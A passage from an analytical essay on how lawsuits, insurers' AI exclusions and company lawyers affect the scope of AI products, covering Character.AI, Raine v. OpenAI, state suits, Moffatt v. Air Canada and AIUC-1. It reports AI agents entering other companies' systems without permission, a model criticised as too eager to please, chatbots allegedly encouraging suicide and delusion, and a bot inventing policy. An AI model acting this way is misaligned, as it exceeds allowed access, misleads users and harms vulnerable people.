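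The bankruptcy gave state officials another way to influence the product. Forty attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). Oregon's attorney general got the court to appoint a monitor to review the proposed sale of users' chats and personal data (Oregon Department of Justice, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026).

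On 2 December, the company named a winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which offered more than $32 million and plans to keep the platform running. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive any accounts of users under 18. It would take over a product for adults, who can still chat with characters about almost anything.

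### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Character.AI sells companionship, whereas ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant that Adam Raine first used for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, four months after he killed himself at 16. They asked the court to order age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide. These measures would not stop ChatGPT from helping with homework, code or travel plans.

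In an amended complaint, the family alleged that OpenAI originally told its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, but later told them to continue such conversations and respond with care. If that is true, the family could point to the earlier, narrower rule as a feasible safer design. OpenAI could reply that refusing is not always safer, because someone in despair may have nobody else to talk to, and a chatbot that ends the conversation can't direct them to a crisis line. So even a dispute over one subject is partly about how a chatbot should handle the conversation, not just whether it should allow it.

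OpenAI's defence relied partly on its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. The company argued that Raine had broken these rules and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The second position would predict this defence from a company with a general product. But the argument is difficult for OpenAI to make, because teenagers predictably ignore terms of use and the company has reported how often people talk to ChatGPT about suicide.

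In November 2025, families and users filed seven more suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides and delusions. Some of the cases that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October 2026 have little to do with any particular function. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old, blames philosophical conversations that allegedly convinced him that life was suffering. Mariah Hill wanted to communicate with someone who had died, and Garrett Works wanted a reliable source of information. Both allege that months of conversation led to psychosis. These are the plaintiffs' accounts, but they suggest that OpenAI couldn't prevent such harm by removing a single function from ChatGPT.

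### What OpenAI changed and what it added

OpenAI quickly added safeguards after the Raine suit and kept adding functions. The table lists the main changes from July 2025 to February 2026.

| Date | Lawsuits and official pressure | New safeguards | New functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | | | An agent that can use websites |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue | Promises parental controls | |
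| September 2025 | FTC inquiry; Senate hearing | Announces age prediction; launches parental controls | Purchases within a chat |
| October 2025 | | Retrains its model to handle distress | Other companies' apps within ChatGPT; a web browser |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits | | Detailed shopping research |
| January 2026 | | Starts using age prediction | ChatGPT Health |
| February 2026 | | Retires the GPT-4o model from ChatGPT | |

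On the day Raine's parents sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and described the changes it planned. Three weeks later, on the day Garcia and Raine's father testified to the Senate, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a system to estimate whether a user is under 18. ChatGPT would not flirt with users identified as minors or discuss suicide with them, even for creative writing. These restrictions remove some uses, but only for one age group.

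Parental controls let a parent who links accounts with a teenager set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off voice, memory and image generation. OpenAI may also alert the parent if it detects signs of acute distress. Families therefore decide whether a teenager gets a narrower product. OpenAI's October update changed ChatGPT's behaviour for users of all ages. The company reported that advice from more than 170 clinicians had helped it reduce unsatisfactory answers by 65% to 80% in conversations about subjects such as self-harm and psychosis.

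On 29 September, the company released both the parental controls, which made the chatbot more cautious with some users, and in-chat purchases, which gave it a new task.

Sorting users by age can even make a product broader. In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive because of concerns about mental health and now planned to relax the limits for most adults. From December, adults who proved their age would be able to generate erotica. Without age checks, OpenAI would have had to either offer this material to children too or refuse it to adults. The company later postponed the erotica plan, so wanting to protect minors did not simply lead to looser rules for adults.

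OpenAI came closest to withdrawing something plaintiffs had attacked when it retired GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law's claims focus on how OpenAI designed and released this model, which critics considered too eager to please. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, before the Raine suit, but restored it to paying users within days because many of them complained. When it retired the model for good in February 2026, it said few people still used it. Lawsuits may have made the decision easier, but ChatGPT's scope stayed the same because newer models performed the same tasks.

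The Raine suit probably at least sped up the parental controls, because OpenAI promised them on the day of the suit and released them within five weeks. Age prediction is harder to attribute to the suit, because by then the FTC and the Senate were also examining how chatbots affect children.

### The states' lawsuits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, the attorney general alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expected other plaintiffs to model their own cases on the complaint and legislators to treat it as a list of problems to ban.

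Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They point to its age rating for the app, its promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and its description of ChatGPT as trustworthy. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

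A company can respond to a charge of deception by making its product as safe as it claimed, or by claiming less. OpenAI could raise ChatGPT's age rating and describe its weaknesses more plainly without removing any functions. Medical device law creates a similar incentive, because a company can change its legal position by changing its wording. The data claims give OpenAI a more direct reason to check ages, since it cannot obtain a parent's consent unless it knows which users are children.

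The states' examples of harm range from encouraging suicide to giving poor tax advice. A court that accepted all of them would find it harder to list functions to remove than to order general measures such as testing, warnings and age checks. The states can also obtain such measures without a trial. In August 2026, Meta settled similar accusations about children's use of Facebook and Instagram. It agreed to make many changes to both services and may have to pay about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

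Such an order would constrain OpenAI more than a damages award, which a company can pay without changing what it does. The eight suits are less than two months old, so they cannot have led to any of the safeguards in the table.

### The Florida State University shooting

A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

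The first part of this defence resembles the argument that protects telephone makers from liability. People ask a general assistant about guns because they hunt, write novels or study history, and a company cannot infer a plan to kill from such questions alone. The comparison weakens if a user reveals violent intentions over many conversations, because OpenAI, unlike a telephone maker, stores and scans those conversations.

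The second part depends on whether OpenAI had any duty to people who never used ChatGPT. American courts do not usually require one party to protect strangers from another person's crimes. An important exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist may have to protect someone a patient threatens. A chatbot company has no patients, but a plaintiff might argue that it encourages users to confide in its product as they would in a therapist.

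If a court imposed a duty to warn, a company's most direct response would be to monitor conversations more closely and report more users to the police. OpenAI promised to refer more cases to the police after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. It had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police, and the Canadian government demanded an explanation. The change came from political pressure, and it reduced users' privacy somewhat without removing any of ChatGPT's functions.

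### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A company can also be liable for a bot with a very narrow job. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, published on another page of its website, did not allow such refunds after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

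Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

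*Moffatt v. Air Canada* supports the argument that a stated purpose makes a company easier to sue. Moffatt could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's own policy, and he had an obvious reason to trust an airline about its fares. Warnings about errors helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim in *Walters v. OpenAI*, but an airline would look absurd if it told customers not to rely on what it says about its own rules.

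There is only weak evidence that the ruling led Air Canada to narrow its service. Journalists who visited its website days later found no chatbot, but the airline did not confirm that it had removed the bot because of the case. The award was small enough to give the airline little reason to do so. If each conversation with the bot saved a hypothetical C$5 in staff time, about 160 conversations would cover the award.

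Two other companies responded differently to errors by similar bots, without any court ruling. The delivery company DPD switched off the AI part of its British chatbot in January 2024, after a customer got it to swear and criticise the company. It did so because of embarrassment rather than liability. The maker of Cursor, a programming tool, kept its support bot after the bot invented a company policy in April 2025, and changed only the bot's emails, which it began to label as AI-generated. These examples are too few to show what most companies did, but they give no sign that *Moffatt* led companies in general to cut back their chatbots.

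### Agents that enter other companies' systems

Agents can harm people and companies that have no connection with the user, a risk that chatbots mostly do not create. In 2026, AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission, including in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. Such a request usually comes before an investigation, and it means OpenAI could face penalties for destroying relevant records.

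The eight states went further in October, citing OpenAI's admissions about the incident to argue that its agents may commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Iowa brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

Existing law does not cover these incidents well. A company like Hugging Face would get little help from American negligence law, which often excludes purely financial losses, or from the new EU directive, under which only individuals can claim. The main federal hacking law applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation, and it is unclear whose intention counts if the agent chose the method itself.

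Proving what happened may be easier than in the chatbot cases, because a company that hosts software usually keeps records of who entered its systems and what they did there. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts do not always need to understand an AI system's inner workings. If a driverless car runs a red light, a judge can infer fault from that. By the same reasoning, an agent's break-in could itself be evidence that its developer had failed to control it.

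A developer cannot remove this risk just by selling a narrower product, especially if the incident happens during testing, before release. The developer would do better to isolate its tests from the internet, withhold passwords or require a person to approve certain actions. These measures limit the agent's autonomy rather than its scope. Calo told Axios that negligence law could still encourage stronger testing and controls, as it had in computer security.

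OpenAI has so far kept expanding what its agents do for the public despite the legal risk. It began releasing Dots, a system of autonomous agents within ChatGPT, on 1 October 2026, four months after Florida sued and two weeks before the other eight states did. OpenAI may have added protections to Dots because of the earlier incidents, but it still gave a general-purpose product more freedom to act.

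### Tasks, users or behaviour

So far, lawsuits and the pressures around them have done far more to change who can have certain conversations with a chatbot and how it behaves in them than to reduce the range of tasks it can do. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors but kept it for adults. OpenAI removed some sensitive subjects for minors and changed how ChatGPT responds to distress, but continued to add functions.

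The three-use example helps explain why a company might exclude some users instead of dropping a use. Under strict liability, use C earns $4 million a year but costs $1 million in care and $4.5 million in remaining harm, so the company drops it. But suppose that minors account for 10% of C's earnings and half of its remaining harm. If the company excludes them, C earns $3.6 million and costs $1 million in care and $2.25 million in harm. That leaves a profit of $350,000, so the company keeps C for adults if checking ages costs less than that.

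This solution works only if the company can identify the vulnerable group. Age is fairly easy to estimate or check, but a company cannot ask adults to prove that they are unlikely to become delusional. This makes Hill's and Works's claims harder to address than those of the teenagers' families. To protect adults like them, OpenAI has to either make ChatGPT detect warning signs during a conversation or end long personal conversations for all users, which would remove much of what people use it for.

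Character.AI did remove some content for everyone when it could easily separate that content from the rest. In September 2025, Disney demanded that it stop using Disney's characters without permission, and the company took them down. Disney could object to specific characters under copyright law, whereas a plaintiff who objects to emotional dependence can't identify a similar set to remove. After the removal, users could still have the same kinds of conversation with thousands of other characters.

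OpenAI added functions after it was sued, but it might have added even more without the lawsuits. The postponed plan for erotica may be an example, though legal risk is only one of several possible reasons for the delay. Public lists of changes also leave out any function that a company dropped on its lawyers' advice before anyone outside had heard of it.

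## What insurers exclude, and whether cover depends on how narrow a system is

Business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who cannot prove they are insured, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. A company that wants such customers may therefore have to build a system that an insurer will cover.

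### How an insurer could influence a design

An insurer can refuse to cover a product, charge more for riskier versions, or require tests and limits as a condition of the policy. Refusing takes almost no data, because the insurer only has to be unsure about the risk. To set a price, it needs to know how often each kind of product leads to a claim and how much those claims cost. To set a condition, it needs good reason to think a precaution reduces losses, and engineers can provide that before there are many claims to study.

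In the example with three uses, whether the company keeps C can depend on whether the insurer prices each use separately. Suppose the company is strictly liable and fully insured, and the insurer adds 20% to the expected harm for its own costs and profit. With separate prices, cover for C costs $5.4 million a year. After $1 million of spending on care, C loses $2.4 million, so the company drops it. But an insurer that knows only the total harm might charge a share of the assistant's earnings. With care, the three uses together do $9 million of harm, so the premium is $10.8 million, or 54% of the $20 million the assistant earns. C's share of the premium is $2.16 million, so the company makes $840,000 a year from C and keeps offering it.

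A premium based on earnings also gives the company no reason to pay for precautions. Without them, the harm would double to $18 million and the insurer would have to charge $21.6 million, more than the assistant earns. An insurer that cannot price individual uses therefore has a strong reason to make precautions a condition of cover.

Insurers do not yet have the data to set detailed prices. They have claims records for driverless cars, but for chatbots and agents they have little more than counts of lawsuits. Americans had filed more than 700 suits over generative AI by April 2026, according to *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve* (The Intelligence Council, 2026). A study by the broker Gallagher found that AI-related suits rose by 137% from 2024 to 2025. About 23% of the cases concerned patents or copyright, so they are of little use for estimating the risk of injuries.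 Carrier Management adds that the figures come from Testudo, a firm that sells AI insurance. Lawsuit counts also omit the number of systems in use and the final cost of the cases.

Even with good records, insurers would need years to tell the claim rates of narrow and broad products apart. Suppose an insurer covers 100 makers of narrow products, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year, and 100 makers of broad products, each with a 2% chance. In any one year, there is about a 40% chance that the narrow group will have at least as many claims as the broad one.

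Insurers also worry about receiving many claims at once. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, lists the reasons insurers give for pulling back from AI cover: AI systems are opaque, losses are hard to model, and one failure could do widespread harm. An insurer can normally rely on most customers having no accident in a given year. But if a thousand companies run their products on the same general-purpose model, a fault in it could lead to a thousand claims at once. Narrowing each product would not remove this risk, because they would all still share the model.

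### The three standard exclusions

Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional endorsements (policy amendments), each of which removes cover for certain kinds of harm "arising out of" generative AI.

| Endorsement | Policy it changes | Harm it removes from cover |
|---|---|---|
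| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

General liability insurance is the basic policy businesses buy to cover claims by outsiders. "Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. A shop whose policy contained only CG 40 48 would not be covered if its chatbot defamed a customer, but might be covered if the chatbot's advice led the customer to mix dangerous cleaning products. CG 40 47 would remove cover in both cases. The third endorsement applies to a separate policy that covers harm from goods a business has sold or work it has finished.

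ISO defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create "content or responses", such as text, images or code. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* contrasts this with "regular AI", which processes data and makes decisions. A credit-scoring model should therefore fall outside the definition. A program that finds tumours in scans probably falls outside it too, although an insurer could argue that "refer this patient" is a response.

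The definition depends on a product's technology, not on how many tasks it performs. The clinic's appointment assistant does only one job, but because it runs on a large language model, it is treated the same as a chatbot that answers questions about anything. Its maker could restore cover by replacing the model with a fixed menu of questions, but not by giving the assistant fewer tasks. Older kinds of AI usually do only one job, so the exclusions may still favour narrow products indirectly.

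Some products, such as UpDoc's diabetes app, combine a language model with a fixed algorithm. If the language model recorded the wrong unit and the algorithm then set a dangerous dose, an insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. That argument would be much weaker if the injury came from a bug in the algorithm.

### Berkley's wider exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley has written what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover claims against a company's directors, claims over errors in professional or technical work, and claims about the management of benefit plans. The exclusion removes cover for claims arising from any use, development or deployment of AI, and from what a company has said about AI. It applies even if the policyholder fails to notice that someone else's material came from an AI system, according to Insurance Journal.

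The insurer Berkley defines AI to include any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, a post on Policyholder Pulse, a blog by lawyers who represent insurance customers, points out that this could include machine assistance that companies have used for years. Hamilton, another insurer, has used wording limited to generative AI, with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney among its examples.

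| Product | Scope | ISO definition | Berkley definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring model | Narrow | Outside | Inside |
| Tumour-finding program | Narrow | Probably outside | Inside |
| Clinic assistant on a language model | Narrow | Inside | Inside |
| General chatbot | Broad | Inside | Inside |

A company whose policy has Berkley's exclusion could not regain cover by making its AI narrower or switching to an older technique. It could only use less AI, buy cover elsewhere or bear any losses itself.

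### How widely insurers use the exclusions

Insurers normally file new wording with state regulators before they use it, so a filing shows that an insurer is interested in an exclusion but not that any customer has lost cover. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which relays a Financial Times report, names AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley as insurers seeking exclusions. AIG told the Financial Times it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In May 2026, PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* added Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Regulators approved the requests from Berkshire Hathaway and Chubb, according to Newsquawk's *Berkshire Hathaway (BRK.B) and Chubb (CB) win approval to drop AI insurance*, which relays a report by The Information.

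It is less clear who has adopted the ISO forms. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in the summer of 2026 that he did not know how many insurers had. By September, CG 40 47 and its companions were on thousands of general liability policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). Two days after that article, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. Testudo's co-founder had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately, which would have benefited Testudo because it sells the excluded cover.

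Insurers disagree about whether excluding AI is sensible. Lam argues that without exclusions, some insurers would refuse to insure a business at all. John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk, because an aggressive exclusion makes a policy harder to sell.

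No leading case has yet shown how courts will read the new wording. American courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. If a lawsuit mixes claims about AI with claims about ordinary mismanagement, the insurer may have to pay to defend the whole case. Policyholder Pulse adds that courts may reject an exclusion that would leave a policy covering almost nothing, an argument that should work best for companies whose main business is AI.

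The general liability exclusions mainly affect the many businesses that use AI, such as a retailer with a chatbot on its website. Such a business rarely decides how many tasks the underlying model can perform, but it can decide whether to use the chatbot or ask its insurer for better terms. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, another law firm's guide, recommends negotiating an exception for incidental use of AI. That would benefit businesses that give AI a minor role, whether the tool is broad or narrow.

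### How the laboratories cover themselves

The companies that decide how broad a general-purpose model will be get relatively little of their protection from insurers. OpenAI, with help from the broker Aon, obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to the Financial Times article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. The newspaper's sources agreed that the cover was far less than OpenAI might need for the lawsuits it faced.

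According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI considered setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims, and Anthropic was already using its own funds for part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. Even a $300 million policy would have paid only a fifth of that settlement. EconoFact, a site where economists explain policy questions, says it is unclear how much of the total is coming from Anthropic's own funds.

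In its filing of 26 October 2026, made as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). A single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the money or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The filing's firmer disclosures are that insurance did not pay the whole copyright settlement, that directors' insurance was getting more expensive, and that Anthropic had promised to cover some customers' legal losses without limit (Sellers, 2026,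 *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

Anthropic can afford to pay most claims itself. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that it had about $131 billion on hand, and the copyright settlement equals little more than 1% of that. A company that pays its own claims has a direct reason to prevent harm, though that reason stops growing once losses are large enough to bankrupt it. But no outsider inspects its products or sets a price that shows which uses are risky. The same is true if it creates a captive, an insurance company it owns. Fenwick recommends captives for risks that other insurers refuse.

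A small policy also limits the insurer's financial interest in preventing a catastrophe. If the policy pays at most $300 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion. It might still demand safeguards against smaller accidents, but it has no financial reason to ask OpenAI to give up a profitable use because of an unlikely catastrophe.

CSIS suggests that the federal government could provide a backstop by paying for losses above a set amount. Insurers might then offer more cover and have more say over how AI systems are designed. But if the government charged nothing for this protection, companies would have less reason to drop the uses most likely to cause a catastrophe.

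### Insurance written for AI

Some insurers sell policies for AI, and several of these depend in some way on the system's scope. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. The maker of a system promises its customers a level of accuracy, and Munich Re pays if the system falls short. Armilla, an agency that issues policies for underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, has covered losses from AI that performs worse than it did when the policy began.

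Both kinds of cover need a task with answers that someone can check. Suppose a support bot answers 10,000 questions a month, and its accuracy falls from 95% when an insurer first tests it to 85% later. Wrong answers have risen from 500 to 1,500 a month, and both sides can measure the decline. A program that finds eye disease is just as easy to test, but an assistant that discusses philosophy, tax and grief has no single accuracy rate to insure. These policies therefore favour narrow uses, though not necessarily narrow models, since a company could insure a general-purpose model's performance in one job.

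Testudo's policy was designed to cover financial loss, injury, property damage, defamation, copyright infringement and leaks of private data caused by generative AI, without long audits. According to Independent Agent, Testudo accepts businesses that use another company's AI but not, for now, the companies that develop it or vendors that adapt a general-purpose model into a specific product. A vendor that turned such a model into an appointment assistant could not apply for cover, even though a clinic that bought the assistant could. Testudo's reason was that developers and vendors can already buy technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's products and services. However, Fenwick reports that some insurers now exclude AI's output from those policies too.

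The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up founded to insure AI agents, comes closest to making scope a condition of cover. Its standard, AIUC-1, combines rules on security, safety, reliability and other matters with tests by outside auditors. One safety requirement is that companies prevent their agents from producing answers outside their intended scope, such as medical advice from a shop's support agent. Other requirements limit an agent's autonomy by restricting which tools it can use and what it can do with them.

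The AIUC-1 standard requires a company to define its agent's scope, but the company can define it broadly. In early 2026, ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents to many kinds of business, announced that it had obtained insurance after AIUC-1 certification. Each of its customers can give an agent a narrow job. The certificate is evidence of testing and guardrails, but it did not require ElevenLabs to serve fewer industries.

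It is harder to say whether narrower products cost less to insure. AIUC's founders have said safer agents should get better terms, but an agent may be safer because it is better tested, not because it is narrower. Insurers rarely publish prices for individual AI products, so outsiders cannot compare the price of insuring a medical function sold alone with the price of insuring the same function inside a general assistant.

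### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurers faced a similar problem when computer attacks became common. Older policies did not mention such attacks and so sometimes covered them by default, which the industry called "silent cyber". Merck, a drug company, claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance after the NotPetya attack of 2017, and New Jersey courts held that an exclusion for acts of war did not apply. Insurers responded to such risks with clearer exclusions, clauses that granted cover, and separate cyber policies. Fenwick sees AI following the same path, but faster and with less agreement among insurers.

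In the 2010s, insurers had too little history to price the new cyber policies and suffered heavy losses, according to Semafor. They later raised premiums, narrowed the cover and used more data to estimate risk. After a wave of ransomware (attacks that lock a victim's files until it pays), many insurers began to ask for backups and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

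These conditions changed how carefully businesses ran their computers far more than what they used them for. A law firm that wanted cover added a second step to its login but kept its email, online records and payment system. If AI insurance develops in the same way, it will support the third position, that liability changes how careful companies are more than how broad their systems are. According to *Chubb CEO Greenberg* (Hemenway, 2026), Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, thinks the industry can handle AI as it has handled earlier emerging risks. But Chubb has also sought permission to exclude AI.

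The comparison has limits. Multi-factor authentication works in much the same way across very different businesses, and insurers could see that customers without it were hacked more often. Nobody has yet identified one precaution that prevents so many different AI failures. If testing cannot make a general assistant predictable enough to insure, an insurer may find it easier to limit what the assistant is used for than to require more precautions.

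### Whether cover has changed any design

There is no well-documented case of a company removing a task from an AI product because an insurer refused to cover it or charged too much. ElevenLabs submitted to testing to obtain cover, but such testing also reassures customers, so insurance may not have been the main reason. OpenAI kept adding functions to ChatGPT while its insurance covered far less than its possible losses.

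This is partly because the exclusions are new. Most business policies last a year, so many companies may have first received the ISO wording during 2026, and a redesign would take longer. A company might also drop a product without announcing it after its broker failed to find cover.

Pressure from insurers to build narrower systems is most likely to appear first among small companies that sell AI to hospitals, banks and other cautious customers. These companies cannot pay large claims themselves, and they may lose a sale without proof of insurance. Limiting a system to one use with measurable results could be the easiest way for them to get a policy. A laboratory with billions of dollars can offer a general assistant without insurance.

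## What company lawyers change: the product, its launch date or its wording

Before anyone insures or buys a product, lawyers can have the company remove a function, delay the launch, limit customers' use by contract, or reword its claims about the product. Only removing a function clearly narrows the system's scope. A delay doesn't change the range of uses, and a new contract or advertisement may change who is responsible for a use while the system still performs it.

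Outsiders rarely learn what a company's lawyers advised. American law generally lets companies keep confidential legal advice out of court, and few publish it. Most of the evidence is therefore what companies did and the reasons they gave, and a company may prefer to present a legal worry as concern for its users.

### Functions that companies removed

Character.AI removed Disney's characters after a copyright complaint, which reduced the app's content more than it limited what the app could do. The company later banned open-ended chat for minors, a much larger cut, but did not attribute the ban to legal advice.

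Functions that lawyers stop before launch leave almost no public trace. Lawyers may have kept ChatGPT Health out of much of Europe at launch. The clearest documented removal is still DuPont's refusal to supply material for permanent implants.

### Google's delay with LaMDA

Google had built a general-purpose chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), but had not opened it to the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. At a company meeting in December, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. The company worried that the system would give answers that sounded right but were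 badly wrong. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes Dean saying Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup".

The reason they gave was reputational rather than legal. People use Google to look up facts, so a chatbot that made them up could drive users away even if nobody sued. But false statements could also lead to defamation claims, and a large company can pay more in damages than a start-up can, so Dean's comparison fits either motive.

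Google's next steps suggest that legal risk was not decisive. After ChatGPT's success, it set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and pushed the staff who checked AI products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. It also planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. In March 2023, it gave the public access to Bard, a chatbot that at first ran on a version of LaMDA. The law had barely changed in those few months, but waiting now meant losing users to OpenAI. If Google's lawyers had contributed to the delay, competition outweighed their concerns. The delay had no lasting effect on scope, since Bard answered questions on almost any subject.

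### Uses that contracts restrict

OpenAI mostly changed the wording of its usage policies on 29 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). Users may not provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Some lawyers celebrated the change as a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT, but ChatGPT still drafted contracts for people who asked, and OpenAI said it had not changed how the model behaved. The company also prohibits the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The Post Millennial quotes that line in *ChatGPT can no longer give health, legal advice*, a headline that repeats the mistake about a ban.

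Google and Anthropic have set similar limits. Google's policy, as revised in December 2024, prohibits automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as healthcare, law, employment and housing, unless a human supervises them. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 is stricter about businesses that use its model, Claude, to advise the public on subjects such as law, medicine and insurance. A qualified professional must review the advice before the customer receives it, and the business must disclose that it is using AI.

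All three companies allow medical and legal uses as long as a human takes part, so these rules limit autonomy more than scope. The customer has to provide that person. Under Anthropic's *K12 DPA*, a contract for schools, the school must judge whether an answer suits its purpose and when a person should review it. The school must also tell its users to check factual statements before relying on them. Customers' lawyers may add further limits. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a guide from the law firm Baker Donelson, advises healthcare organisations to have a licensed provider oversee or review every clinical interaction that involves AI. A hospital that followed this advice would use the model more cautiously, but the developer would not have to change the model.

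Lawyers disagree about how much protection such terms give. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI wanted to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, thought the policy would make malpractice claims harder, because a client normally has to show that someone agreed to give legal advice. Oliver Roberts, another lawyer, said OpenAI might be able to countersue a user who broke its terms, but doubted that anyone yet knew whether the terms would work as a defence. He expected the policy to hurt people who represent themselves in court, because they would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice.

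OpenAI also has to consider state rules that reserve the practice of law for licensed lawyers. In 2014, South Carolina's Supreme Court held that LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents, was not practising law when it helped customers fill in forms with their own information. The ruling is only partly reassuring for OpenAI, because ChatGPT can choose a contract's clauses as well as fill in the names.

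### Promises to cover copyright claims

Contracts can also encourage customers to use a product more widely. In 2023, Microsoft promised to cover paying customers' legal losses from copyright claims, a promise called an *indemnity*. Google and OpenAI made similar promises to business customers later that year, and Anthropic's commercial terms included one from January 2024. These indemnities generally exclude customers who knowingly copy someone's work, and they offer little protection to people who use free versions.

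Suppose an advertising agency would earn $50,000 a year by using AI to draft slogans and pictures, but expects copyright claims to cost it $60,000. It would not use AI for this work. If the developer covers the claims, the agency gains $50,000 by using AI, and the developer pays the $60,000. The developer may still profit if its promise to cover claims attracts many other customers whose work carries less risk.

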